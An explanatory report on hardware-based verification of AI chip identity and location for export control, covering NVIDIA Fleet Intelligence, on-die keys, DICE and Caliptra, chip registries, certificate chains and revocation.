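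Hopper GPUs do have keys, so a lack of keys doesn't explain the gap. In Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald says that timed location checks use a feature that lets modern GPUs prove their identity, and the article reports a successful demonstration on H100s. NVIDIA doesn't explain the gap, but its setup guide may point to the reason. Attestation in Fleet Intelligence applies to systems that are *not* in confidential-computing mode, a setting that protects data while the GPU is working on it. If Hopper GPUs produce signed evidence only in that mode, the check can't work on an ordinary Hopper server. The gap affects chips that smugglers are known to trade. Transformer cites a New York Times report that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell H100s.

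NVIDIA has promised more on location than its documentation describes. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes how customers can sort machines into "compute zones", which can stand for data centres, states or countries. A new machine starts out as "Unassigned", and the customer creates the zones and assigns machines to them, so a machine's zone shows only where the customer says it is. The guide doesn't describe any way of measuring where a machine is, though NVIDIA may be timing replies on its own servers, as Reuters' sources described.

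An auditor would also do better to get the records from NVIDIA than from the customer. Customers can download their inventory as a spreadsheet, which anyone can edit, and they decide how long the service keeps their data (365 days by default).

### The requirement of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, audits them. NVIDIA said its new safeguards were meant to "combat smuggling and diversion", according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

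The announcement left out many details. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) noted that nobody yet knew when the requirement would start, which generations of chips it would cover, or what would happen to companies that refused. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* likewise found no disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties. CBS News wrote that the rule would apply to "some" overseas providers, while other reports said it covered non-US neoclouds in general. TecnoAndroid pointed out that NVIDIA hadn't explained how it would verify location during an audit. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, a Bloomberg report, the neoclouds have to "provide additional information" about where their products are, which could mean a timed cryptographic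 check or a filled-in form.

For chip identity, the chip's generation matters most. If the rule covers Hopper, a neocloud with only H100s could install the agent and comply fully without ever sending NVIDIA proof of which chips it has.

NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Press reports give no breakdown by generation, so it isn't clear how many of these GPUs return signed evidence. The figure is also fairly modest, given that NVIDIA's own cloud service runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs and Grunewald told Transformer that a single smuggled shipment can contain 10,000. As TecnoAndroid observed, the number indicates how widely customers use the service but is little evidence of how well it works against diversion.

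Neoclouds may not be the main problem either. Grunewald said that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Such a company doesn't need to rent out computing power, so a rule for neoclouds may never apply to it.

In prepared testimony to a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described Fleet Intelligence as a technology to help detect and prevent diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Sözcü's *Çip kaçakçılığından evlilik dışı ilişkiye! Nvidia CEO'su 11 saat sorgulandı* reported that he also said no company could stop smuggling on its own. Huang acknowledged at the hearing that computers with NVIDIA's chips had been smuggled into China.

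### When a chip stops answering

A holder who can't forge an answer to an identity check can still decline to give one. With Fleet Intelligence, they can do this with a single command that either stops the agent or erases its credentials. NVIDIA suggests erasing the credentials when a customer decommissions a machine, switches to a different service or has trouble logging in, which are all innocent reasons.

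Chips also stop responding because they break or the network fails. The verifier can fail too. If NVIDIA's attestation service is down, Intel's service returns an error and no result. Other chips don't respond because they are in storage. Huang told senators that computers with NVIDIA's chips often sit in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before being set up, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). He was talking about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the Justice Department is investigating over possible smuggling to China. Megaspeed blocked some of NVIDIA's attempts to look inside the boxes, he said, and NVIDIA stopped selling to the company, although it had not found proof of smuggling. A chip in a box has no power and can't sign anything, so a remote verifier couldn't tell from the lack of a response whether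 the chip was still there.

Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that smugglers have diverted 100 of 10,000 chips, that all 100 stop responding to identity checks, and that 5% of the other chips also stop responding at some point in the year. Then 495 chips that were not diverted stop responding too, so about one in six unresponsive chips has been diverted. Punishing anyone on those odds would be unfair, but they are easily high enough to justify an inspection.

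If 2,000 chips from one buyer stop responding in the same week, separate breakdowns are an unlikely explanation, though a power cut might explain it. IAPS expects regulators to watch groups of chips with a buyer or shipping company in common, for example, rather than individual chips. It also suggests investigating chips whose response times suddenly change, which may mean that somebody has moved them or that the data centre has changed its internet provider.

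Chips that smugglers divert on the way to the customer will never have responded to an identity check. To notice them, the verifier needs a list of the chips that should respond and a date by which each one should start.

Chip holders would have more to lose by ignoring remote checks if chips needed regular approval to keep working. IAPS describes "region locking", in which a chip shuts down or loses some of its capabilities when nobody can verify its location. Without such a mechanism, a chip in Shenzhen that doesn't respond to checks trains models just as well as one that responds every day, and the verifier has to send someone to look for it.

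## Creating, storing and protecting the private key

Remote checks work only while the private key stays inside the chip. How hard it is for the chip's holder to copy the key depends on how the key got into the chip, which circuits can use it, and how much it costs to extract.

Many chips store a random secret instead of the private key. Each time the chip starts, it runs the secret through a calculation that always produces the same key pair. Anyone who learns the secret can calculate the private key, so the secret needs as much protection as the key.

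### Where the secret comes from

The simplest method is to write the secret into the chip at the factory. A hardware security module, a hardened computer that generates and guards keys, generates a random number and sends it to the test equipment, which burns it into the chip's one-time fuses. The manufacturer can check that the numbers are properly random, and the chip needs no special circuits. But because the secret has existed outside the chip, the module's operators or anyone with access to the test equipment could have copied it, and examining the chip would not reveal this. If the manufacturer keeps a list of the secrets, a thief who obtains it can steal every chip's identity without opening any of them. A government could also order the manufacturer to hand over the list, which makes this method hard for the other side in a treaty to accept.

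Alternatively, the chip can generate the secret itself, using a circuit that turns electrical noise into random bits. The chip then computes the key pair and sends out only the public key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends this method for the strongest security, because nobody at the factory has to handle the secret. The method's security depends on the noise circuit. If a fault left the circuit producing only 32 bits of randomness, an attacker could try all 4.3 billion possible secrets and see which one gives the chip's public key.

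CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is an open design for a root of trust that chip companies can build into their data-centre processors. In revision 2.1, the secret can come from the chip's own random number generator, an outside source such as a hardware security module, or a combination of the two. If the chip mixes the two values properly, a thief needs both. The specification is unfinished in places, and gives the secret's length as 384 bits in one passage and 512 in another. CHIPS Alliance's documentation for the start-up code gives 512. A random number of either length is too long to guess.

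Whether the secret came from the factory or the chip, it stays in the fuses when the power is off, and a well-equipped laboratory may be able to read fuses. Caliptra therefore encrypts the secret before storing it. The encryption key is part of the hardware and can be shared by a whole class of chips or unique to each chip. CHIPS Alliance prefers a unique key, which the chip gets from a physical unclonable function.

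### Rebuilding a secret from a PUF

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing differences. It can supply the chip's main secret, which then doesn't need to be stored.

A common type of physical unclonable function (PUF) uses SRAM, the fast memory found on most processors. An SRAM cell has two opposing halves and settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The halves have the same design, but one always comes out of manufacturing slightly stronger, so the cell settles on the same value at almost every start. Together, a few thousand cells give a pattern that nobody chose and that differs from chip to chip.

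In some cells, though, the halves are so evenly matched that temperature, ageing or electrical noise can change the result. If 5% of the bits are wrong at a typical start-up, a 256-bit secret read directly from the cells would contain about 13 wrong bits, and even a single error gives a completely different private key.

The chip corrects these errors with the help of some extra data that it stores when it first leaves the factory. With seven-fold repetition, it works like this:

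1. The chip picks a random key bit, say 1, and writes it seven times: 1111111.
2. It reads seven memory cells, say 0110100, and flips each copy of the key bit where the cell contains a 1. The result, 1001011, is the *helper data*, which the chip stores.
3. At a later start, the chip reads the same cells and gets 0110110, with one error. It uses this reading to flip the helper data in the same way and gets 1111101.
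4. Six of the seven bits are 1, so the chip decides by majority that the key bit is 1.

The helper data doesn't have to be secret, as long as the cells are equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who reads the helper data 1001011 can't tell whether the key bit was 1 and the cells were 0110100, or the key bit was 0 and the cells were 1001011.

The vote gives the wrong answer when at least four of the seven cells are wrong. If errors are independent, the probability of this is

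P = Σ C(7, *i*) × 0.05^*i* × 0.95^(7−*i*), for *i* = 4 to 7, which is about 0.00019,

or 0.02%. That looks small, but the key has 256 bits and all of them have to be right. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − 0.00019)^256, or about 5%. If an operator restarted 10,000 GPUs after a power cut, nearly 500 of them would come up with the wrong key, and to a verifier they would look like impostors. In practice the same weak cells tend to fail again and again, so some chips would fail often and most would hardly ever fail.

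Storing 21 copies of each key bit reduces failures to roughly one wrong key in 3 million starts, but it takes 5,376 cells. Engineers get similar reliability with fewer cells by using codes that protect many bits together. A BCH code, a standard kind of error-correcting code, can add 27 check bits to the 256 key bits and then correct up to three errors among the 283 bits. If the chip also stores each of these bits seven times, it needs 1,981 cells for about the same failure rate.

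Repetition can also leak the key. If 60% of the cells settle at 1, then a key bit is probably 0 when its helper data has more 1s than 0s. An attacker who sees only the helper data could guess about 71% of the key bits correctly with seven copies and about 83% with 21. Designers can compensate for the uneven cells, or start with a longer secret than they need and hash it to a shorter one.

| Source of the secret | Who could have seen it | What remains in the chip with the power off |
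|---|---|---|
| Written in at the factory | The manufacturer, its staff, and anyone who tapped the equipment or stole the records | The secret, in fuses, possibly encrypted |
| Generated on the chip | Nobody, if the design is honest and the test port was closed | The secret, in fuses, possibly encrypted |
| Rebuilt from a PUF | Nobody, on the same conditions | Helper data and the physical differences between cells |

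A PUF makes opening an unpowered chip much less useful, because there is no stored secret to read. But while the chip is running, the secret is in its circuits, just as it would be with fuses. An SRAM PUF also doesn't protect the rest of the chip from tampering.

### Signing without giving up the key

A root of trust signs messages on request but has no command that outputs the key. In Caliptra, a hardware block called the key vault holds the keys, and programs can use a key only by referring to its handle, without seeing the key itself. When the chip starts, the hardware decrypts the secret, derives the chip's identity key from it, and immediately erases the decrypted copy. According to slides from the chip conference Hot Chips (2023), neither Caliptra's start-up code nor its later firmware can read the keys.

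This matters because firmware has bugs. An attacker who takes over the firmware may be able to make the root of trust sign false statements while they stay in control, but they can't copy the key to another machine and sell the chip. To protect Caliptra's most valuable secrets, CHIPS Alliance assumes that the attacker already controls all the changeable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own.

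Debug ports are the obvious way around these protections, because engineers use them to look inside faulty chips and a port with full access would expose the secret. Caliptra erases its secrets before the port opens and switches to a publicly known debug secret. The chip can return to normal only after a complete restart. A repair technician can therefore investigate a broken chip but can't impersonate it. The chip's certificates also record whether debugging is on, so a verifier can reject answers from a chip in debug mode.

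### Tying the working keys to the firmware

A chip that signs everything with one permanent key has another weakness, because altered firmware that can use the key can sign a false report of what the chip is running. The usual remedy is a scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), which gives the chip different working keys whenever its firmware changes. Caliptra uses DICE. The current definition is *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security hardware.

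Each time the chip resets, the following happens:

1. The DICE circuit, or a small piece of trusted code, hashes the first firmware that is about to run.
2. It combines that hash with the chip's secret to calculate CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC)).
3. It blocks all access to the chip's secret until the next reset and erases any traces of it from memory.
4. It passes the CDI to the firmware, which uses it to derive the working keys.

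UDS stands for *unique device secret*, FMC for *first measured code*, and CDI for *compound device identifier*. HMAC is a hash that takes a secret key as well as a message. Nobody can calculate the result without the UDS, and the result doesn't reveal the UDS. Despite its name, the CDI must be kept secret, because anyone who has it can derive the chip's working keys.

The standard also allows a plain hash, CDI = H(UDS ‖ H(FMC)), but the Trusted Computing Group notes that this gives only about half as many bits of security as HMAC with the same algorithm. Manufacturers can choose how to calculate the CDI and what other information to include. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* specifies many of these details and describes HMAC keyed with the UDS as a simple way to implement the scheme.

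If a holder replaces the approved firmware with a version that reports a false measurement, the firmware's hash changes, which also changes the CDI and the working keys. The new keys don't match the certificates for the approved version. The holder can't calculate the old CDI, because the UDS becomes inaccessible before the altered firmware starts.

DICE also makes it possible to recover from some leaks. If a firmware bug reveals the CDI, the manufacturer can fix the bug, and the new firmware will produce a new CDI. The verifier then has to stop accepting keys from the old version. A stolen UDS is much worse because no firmware update will lock the attacker out. The attacker can hash each update and calculate its CDI.

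DICE has to reflect firmware changes in a chip's keys while still letting a verifier recognize the chip. Caliptra does this with a chain of keys. The first, called IDevID, is derived from the UDS and stays the same for the chip's whole life. It signs a certificate for a second key, LDevID, which also depends on random bits that an owner can burn into the chip after buying it. LDevID signs a certificate for a key tied to the first firmware, and the chain continues through the later firmware to a final key, which signs the verifier's nonce. After a firmware update, the later keys change, but the verifier can still follow the certificates back to the same IDevID.

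CHIPS Alliance included the owner's random bits to protect buyers who worry that someone copied the UDS before delivery. A thief who has the UDS but not the new bits can't derive the new LDevID. In export control, the buyer is the suspect, and could burn in new bits to change the LDevID. A chip registry should therefore identify chips by IDevID, or require holders to report any change to LDevID.

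The DICE standard also lets manufacturers update the DICE code itself without changing the CDI. A verifier has to trust that the manufacturer won't install a version that gives away the secret. A US agency may trust an American chip company not to do this, but a Chinese inspectorate probably wouldn't.

### Why the key belongs on the processor's die

A signature proves only that the circuit holding the key is present. If the key is on a separate security chip, a smuggler could remove that chip, leave it behind and ship the processor. A key on the processor's own die moves with the processor.

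The checks that a separate root-of-trust chip makes on the rest of the system are also easier to bypass. CHIPS Alliance thinks a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access could do it, and expects this to be much harder when the root of trust is built into the processor.

Keeping the key away from the main processor's circuits has advantages, though. A small, simple component has fewer bugs, and secrets are less likely to leak through memory or other resources shared with ordinary programs. Designers can get these advantages without a separate chip. Caliptra, for example, runs on its own small processor, isolated from the other circuits on the same die.

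A separate security module may still be the only option for chips that are already in data centres and have no suitable key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* points out that the stock of chips without such protections grows while designers work on new hardware, which makes solutions that work with existing chips especially valuable. But someone would have to attach the module so that any removal is evident, and inspectors would have to visit to check.

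Deciding where to put the key is harder when a processor has several dies. In designs made of chiplets, small dies that share a package, CHIPS Alliance expects that one chiplet's security controller may serve all the others. Its signature then proves only that this one chiplet is present. Rebuilding a modern AI processor from parts would be difficult, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. It suggests pairing components so that they compare identifiers and refuse to work in new combinations. An attacker could copy identifiers that are ordinary numbers, so each component should have its own secret and use it to answer challenges from the others.

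Even a key on the right die doesn't prove that the processor works, because a GPU whose computing cores have failed may still have a working root of trust. An export agency has little reason to care, since nobody will pay much for a broken GPU. But inspectors who have to confirm how much computing power a site has would need to test the cores as well.

### How standards grade tamper resistance

An attacker with unlimited time and money could extract the secret from any chip. Two sets of standards therefore try to grade chips by how much time, skill and equipment this takes.

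The US and Canadian governments use FIPS 140-3 to approve cryptographic modules, which can be anything from a software library to a sealed box. It has four levels, with roughly these requirements for physical protection:

| FIPS 140-3 level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts, with no special defences |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or enclosures that show signs of tampering |
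| 3 | A stronger coating or enclosure; opening a removable cover erases the keys |
| 4 | Detection of attempts to get in from any side, with erasure of the keys, and protection against abnormal temperature and voltage |

A certificate applies only to the module it describes, so a certified encryption library in a GPU's software is not evidence that the key in the silicon is hard to extract.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, comes closer to measuring how much effort an attack takes. Evaluators attack the product, then score the effort by the time it took and the skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment involved. The score corresponds to a basic, enhanced-basic, moderate or high *attack potential*. Makers of chips for bank cards and passports commonly aim for the top grade, AVA_VAN.5, which means the chip withstood attackers with high attack potential.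 These chips are a useful comparison for AI chips because criminals can easily obtain one and take it apart in private, but a bank-card chip is much smaller than an AI chip and uses far less power.

Caliptra's specification is more limited. CHIPS Alliance excludes attacks that open the chip's package, although it lists an expert reading the fuses as a threat and recommends shielding the fuses. Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group (2023) to examine Caliptra under an Open Compute Project review programme. An audit like this can find design mistakes, but it doesn't grade finished chips for tamper resistance.

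### What NVIDIA promises

NVIDIA's main public account of its GPU protections is the August 2025 white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). It describes a root of trust on the GPU die that checks a key in the GPU's fuses and allows only firmware signed by NVIDIA to run. According to the paper, the GPU's confidential-computing mode should withstand "basic physical attacks", such as a device that listens in on the connections between the GPU and the rest of the computer, but it doesn't cover "sophisticated physical attacks". Opening the package to get at the key presumably counts as sophisticated.

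Nertney and Mandakolathur leave certifications out of the white paper's scope, so they don't claim a FIPS 140-3 level or a Common Criteria grade. A certificate may still exist, so a regulator should ask NVIDIA which parts of the GPU any certificate covers and whether the evaluators tried to extract the key.

The key's protection may also depend on the GPU's mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU disables its JTAG debug port in confidential mode, but Fleet Intelligence checks GPUs that are not in that mode. The GPU may well protect its key equally carefully in both modes, but the white paper's list of threats doesn't guarantee that. Outsiders can't easily find out. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), which tries to reconstruct how the protections work, describes a proprietary, complicated system and a lack of public specifications.

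Researchers have extracted secret keys from commercial processors. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) argue that someone with physical access might be able to do the same with NVIDIA's GPUs, though they don't report that anyone has. They propose measuring the hardware instead of relying on keys. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* similarly concludes that today's protected computing environments aren't built for cases where the operator is untrusted and nobody inspects the hardware. Cheaper laboratory equipment is making attacks easier, but chips are also becoming more complex, which makes it harder to find the right circuit.

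One possible improvement is an enclosure that erases the key when somebody breaks in. Banks already use security modules that do this, but AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so the enclosure would have to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in. False alarms would also be expensive. If each enclosure had one false alarm per century, a cluster of 10,000 chips would still lose about 100 keys a year. An enclosure that relies on electronic sensors would also need a battery to protect the chip during shipping and storage.

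A PUF can remove the need for a battery. The chip derives a key from the electrical properties of the enclosure around it rather than from its memory cells. Drilling through the enclosure changes those properties, so the chip can no longer rebuild the key, even if it had no power during the attack. The error correction that compensates for heat and ageing must not also correct for the changes caused by a small hole.

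### What a stolen key is worth

Whether a smuggler would extract keys depends on the cost and the gain. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. A chip costs $30,000 and sells for $45,000 in a restricted country, so hiding one chip is worth $15,000. Developing the extraction method costs $5 million. Each attempt then costs $10,000 in laboratory work, and one in five ruins the chip.

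The smuggler needs the key and a working chip, since a chip that no longer works can't be sold. The cost for each success is

(laboratory work + chance of ruin × price of chip) / chance of success = ($10,000 + 0.2 × $30,000) / 0.8 = $20,000.

The smuggler would lose $5,000 on every chip, even without counting the $5 million. But if practice brings the cost of the laboratory work down to $3,000, the total cost falls to $11,250 and the smuggler makes $3,750 per chip. They would recover the $5 million after 1,334 chips, and a shipment of 10,000 would make a profit of $32.5 million.

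Making the chip fragile can be as effective as making the key hard to reach. If half the attempts ruin the chip, the cost of a successful extraction rises to $36,000, even with cheap laboratory work. If every attempt ruins the chip, extracting a unique key is pointless for a smuggler, who would have no working chip to sell in Shenzhen even though the desktop computer in Penang could use the key to impersonate the ruined one.

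A state that wants to hide chips from a treaty partner may accept costs that a smuggler could not afford. Extracting the keys of 10,000 chips at $20,000 each would cost $205 million, including development. That is less than the $300 million the chips cost, and the state may not be able to get more chips at any price.

Smugglers also compare key extraction with other ways of avoiding a check. If a shell company can sell its chips and stop answering, even a $100 extraction wastes money. Strong key protection becomes important once the verifier investigates chips that don't respond and uses timing to make relays difficult.

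All of this changes if many chips share a secret. Suppose a manufacturer put the same private key in every chip of one model. The smuggler could ruin as many chips as necessary to get it, and then answer for all the others without opening them. With a development cost of $5 million in each case, the cost per hidden chip would be:

| Weakness | Extra cost per chip | Total per chip for 1,000 chips | Total per chip for 100,000 chips |
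|---|---|---|---|
| Unique keys, extracted physically | $20,000 | $25,000 | $20,050 |
| Unique keys, a software flaw reveals them all | $10 | $5,010 | $60 |
| One key shared by all chips | Almost nothing | $5,000 | $50 |

Hiding a chip is worth $15,000, so the first attack is never profitable, while the other two become profitable at about 334 chips. Once the shared key is stolen, the verifier also cannot tell the model's genuine chips from impostors. The DICE standard rules out shared keys by requiring every chip's secret to be statistically unique and uncorrelated with the others. The second requirement also rules out calculating each chip's secret from its serial number and one master key. Anyone who stole that master key could calculate every chip's secret.

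Sharing a secret at a lower level does less damage. If all Caliptra chips of one class use the same key to encrypt the secrets in their fuses, an attacker who finds that key still has to read each chip's fuses, but can then decrypt the secrets. A PUF that gives every chip its own encryption key is therefore the better choice.

The software flaw in the table is harder to prevent, because chips of the same model share their design even when they share no secrets. An update can fix the flaw if it is in firmware that can reach only the working keys. But if it is in permanent start-up code that handles the main secret, the manufacturer can't fix chips it has already sold. It can cancel the stolen keys, but the affected chips will then have no trustworthy identity.

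*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests using several different designs so that one flaw affects only some of the chips. It also suggests that regular replacement should help, since new generations arrive about every two years and manufacturers can fix known flaws in each one. However, the old chips go on the second-hand market with the flaw still in them, at a time when more people know how to exploit it.

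## Certificates, registries and revocation

A chip's signature is useful only to a verifier who knows which public key belongs to that chip. The signature alone doesn't prove this, because someone with a desktop computer can also generate a key pair and claim that the public key belongs to a GPU. Somebody has to record the chip's public key at the factory and keep that record correct for years, through resale, repair and theft.

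### One chip, from wafer test to data centre

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the factory steps for chips that contain Caliptra. With the steps a registry would need added, a chip bound for a cloud company in Penang might have this history:

1. During wafer testing, the test machine writes the die's identifier into its fuses.
2. The tester switches the chip into a manufacturing state, and the secret behind its identity key goes into the fuses.
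3. The chip computes its key pair and sends out a certificate request containing the public key. It attaches an HMAC, the keyed hash described earlier.
4. A hardware security module on an isolated factory network checks the HMAC and signs a certificate that ties the public key to the chip.
5. The tester switches the chip into its production state. The fuses record this, so nobody can switch it back.
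6. The manufacturer sends the identifier and public key to the registry, with itself as the first owner.
7. The chip passes through a server maker and a distributor, and each confirms receipt. They often handle sealed boxes, so they can check only labels and quantities.
8. The Penang company installs the chip. The registry sends a nonce, the chip signs it, and the registry records the company as owner and the data centre as the declared location.
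9. Two years later, the company sells the chip and names the buyer. The entry changes once the buyer has the chip sign a new nonce, and until then the seller remains responsible.

The HMAC in step 3 makes up for a weakness in ordinary certificate requests. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that writes specifications for data-centre hardware, points out that a device signs such a request only with the key being certified. The signature shows that the sender has the private key, but the sender could be a laptop rather than a chip. Without a further check, a dishonest factory worker could collect certificates for chips that don't exist.

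Factories can also leak secrets. OpenTitan is an open root-of-trust design. Its documentation, hosted by Open Se Cura, assumes that neither the chip factory nor the packaging and testing firm can be trusted to keep device secrets or signing keys confidential.

The buyer's signature in steps 8 and 9 protects an honest buyer from a seller who delivers replicas, and an honest seller from a buyer who denies having received anything. It doesn't protect the registry if the buyer and seller are working together, because the seller could keep the chip and relay the nonce to it. A seller also can't prove that a chip is gone, since a seller who still had it could decline to answer.

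Resale is harder to regulate than manufacturing. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a possible US registration rule before the 2024 election, found that two or three American companies could register nearly all high-end AI chips. But making two foreign companies report a sale between them would have required a drastic expansion of US rules on foreign-made products.

### A directory of owners

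*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a directory of chip owners as part of a system for checking whether large AI training runs comply with rules. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory, so a company could escape inspection by owning chips that aren't listed in it.

Shavit's directory therefore starts at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the range used for efficient AI training. An international consortium would monitor their production lines, for example with cameras on key machines. A chain of custody would then track wafers and dies to the final owner, whose name the directory would list beside the chip's identifier. If any went missing on the way, the most recent holder would be responsible.

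That last rule gives every company a reason to count the chips carefully before accepting a delivery. It does little against a shell company that takes responsibility for 10,000 chips and then dissolves, unless the previous holder is also held responsible for choosing such a customer.

The directory would also start out incomplete. Shavit noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all.

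### The chain up to the manufacturer's root key

A regulator can't collect public keys from every factory in person, but it can store one public key, the manufacturer's *root key*, and follow a chain of signatures from that key to the chip.

An NVIDIA GPU's chain has five certificates, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. The root certificate comes first, followed by one for the GPU model and one for the provisioner, the authority that certifies individual GPUs. The provisioner signs the GPU's identity certificate, and the GPU's identity key signs a certificate for the key that signs attestations. The GPU supplies the last two certificates and the driver supplies the others, but the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy so that someone who controls the driver can't invent a root and build a consistent false chain under it.

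Intermediate certificate authorities let the manufacturer keep its root key locked away. For the security modules in its network switches, NVIDIA uses a root authority, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and several signing authorities for each manufacturing facility (NVIDIA, 2026). If someone steals a signing key from one facility, NVIDIA can revoke that authority without affecting the others, though it would have to issue new certificates to the legitimate devices from that facility.

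A stolen signing key is far more valuable than a stolen chip key. With the signing key, the Penang company would no longer have to open its chips. It could sell the real chips, generate 1,000 key pairs on its desktop computer, and sign certificates for them that would all pass.

Checking the key against the registry as well as the chain would stop this. If the manufacturer sent each public key to the registry in step 6, a forged certificate for a real chip contains the wrong key, and a forged certificate for an invented chip has no entry. The thief would have to corrupt the registry too. But none of this restrains a manufacturer that cheats, because the manufacturer writes the entries. It has three main options:

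- It can certify chips that don't exist. A state that should have 50,000 chips under inspection could then account for all of them while using some elsewhere.
- It can load the same secret into two chips and declare only one. If the other never answers a remote check, nobody sees a duplicate.
- It can leave chips out of the record. Recording 1% of 10 million working dies as faulty would hide 100,000 chips, so anyone monitoring a factory has to count the rejects and watch their destruction.

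A manufacturer can also lose a signing key without theft. Richardson (2025) warns in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* that when devices contain the matching public key, replacing it can mean recalling every device. Richardson cites the leak of keys belonging to MSI, a computer maker, as a case where this problem has already occurred.

A manufacturer can replace its root key without changing the chips. The root public key is stored on the verifiers' computers, so they can install a new one, and the manufacturer can sign new certificates for the chips' existing keys. The keys that approve firmware are harder to replace because the chips themselves must recognise them. Caliptra's reference design has room in the fuses for the hashes of 16 such keys, with bits for cancelling old ones.

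### TSMC's production records

Even an accurate record can be altered later. Cankaya worries that an employee helping smugglers could erase chips from TSMC's production database. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of process secrets. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from company screens. Someone with that kind of access might also be able to edit records.

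Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a *cryptographic commitment* to its list of chip identifiers, a short value that reveals nothing about the list but no longer matches it if anyone alters the list. One hash of the whole list would do this, but proving that a chip was on the list would mean disclosing all the others. A *Merkle tree* avoids this problem by hashing the entries in pairs.

With four chips, A to D, TSMC first hashes each identifier to get *h*A, *h*B, *h*C and *h*D. It then hashes the results in pairs:

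*h*AB = H(*h*A ‖ *h*B), *h*CD = H(*h*C ‖ *h*D), root = H(*h*AB ‖ *h*CD).

TSMC publishes only the root. To prove later that chip C was in the list, it reveals C's identifier, *h*D and *h*AB. The verifier computes *h*C, then *h*CD, then the root, and compares the result with the published value. A false entry would pass only if someone found two inputs with the same hash.

Each doubling of the list adds one hash to the proof. A tree with 23 levels of pairing has room for 2²³ = 8,388,608 chips, and one with 24 levels has room for 16,777,216. A list of 10 million chips therefore needs 24 levels, so the proof for one chip contains 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes.

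The hashes in a proof could still reveal the identifiers of neighbouring chips. Because ECIDs follow the layout of the wafer, someone who received *h*D could hash the roughly 1,500 likely identifiers from the same lot until one matched. TSMC can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each identifier before hashing it.

Cankaya suggests publishing a new root whenever TSMC adds a batch, without disclosing the batch's size. If all the batches go into one growing tree, TSMC should also prove that each new version contains the old one unchanged. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for website certificates that Cankaya takes as a model, includes such proofs.

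The published root doesn't show how many chips are in the list, so a treaty inspector who wanted a total would need the list itself. Cankaya's proposal would let cleared inspectors see it. At 32 bytes per entry, 10 million entries take up 320 MB, so an ordinary laptop could store the list and recompute the root.

If TSMC's records were false when it made the commitment, the root would preserve the falsehood. Cankaya considers this "somewhat contrived", because somebody would have had to arrange secret production before governments had much reason to want it. That argument is good for chips made years ago, but much weaker for chips made during treaty negotiations between governments, when both sides know that unrecorded chips would be valuable. If an unlisted chip later turned up, the commitment would prevent TSMC from quietly adding it to the old list, but somebody would have to find the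 chip first.

The record also stops when the chip leaves the factory, so proof that TSMC made a chip in March doesn't show who had it in June. Cankaya mentions a scheme by Zhang and Guin in which every company in the supply chain signs the ECID as it hands over the chip. An investigation would then start with the last company that admitted having the chip.

Cankaya infers from normal factory practice that TSMC still has complete records. The proposed commitment also covers only identifiers. Remote verifiers would benefit more if NVIDIA published a similar commitment to the public keys it certifies. A thief who signed a certificate next year could not then pass it off as one from this year's production.

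### Noticing and cancelling a stolen key

The clearest sign of a copied key is its use in two distant places at nearly the same time. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply in 4 ms and, a second later, a landmark in Frankfurt receives a reply made with the same key, also in 4 ms. By the fibre formula, each device is within 400 km of its landmark. The cities are about 10,000 km apart, so two devices must have the key.

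As with copied serial numbers, a careful smuggler will keep the real chip from responding to checks. A duplicate is more likely to appear when the thief doesn't own the chip, for example when a factory worker has kept a copy of the secret, or when somebody buys a diverted chip in good faith and tries to register it. Otherwise, the theft may be discovered only when customs officers seize a chip whose key was used elsewhere, such as in Penang, that same morning.

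The manufacturer can then revoke the chip's certificate. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a live service for checking whether this has happened. The verifier sends the certificate's number, and the service returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In NVIDIA's example the answer is valid for one day, so a verifier that reuses saved answers could accept a chip for up to a day after its certificate is revoked. Under the general standard for such services, "good" may mean only that no certificate with that number has been revoked, even if the manufacturer never issued one.

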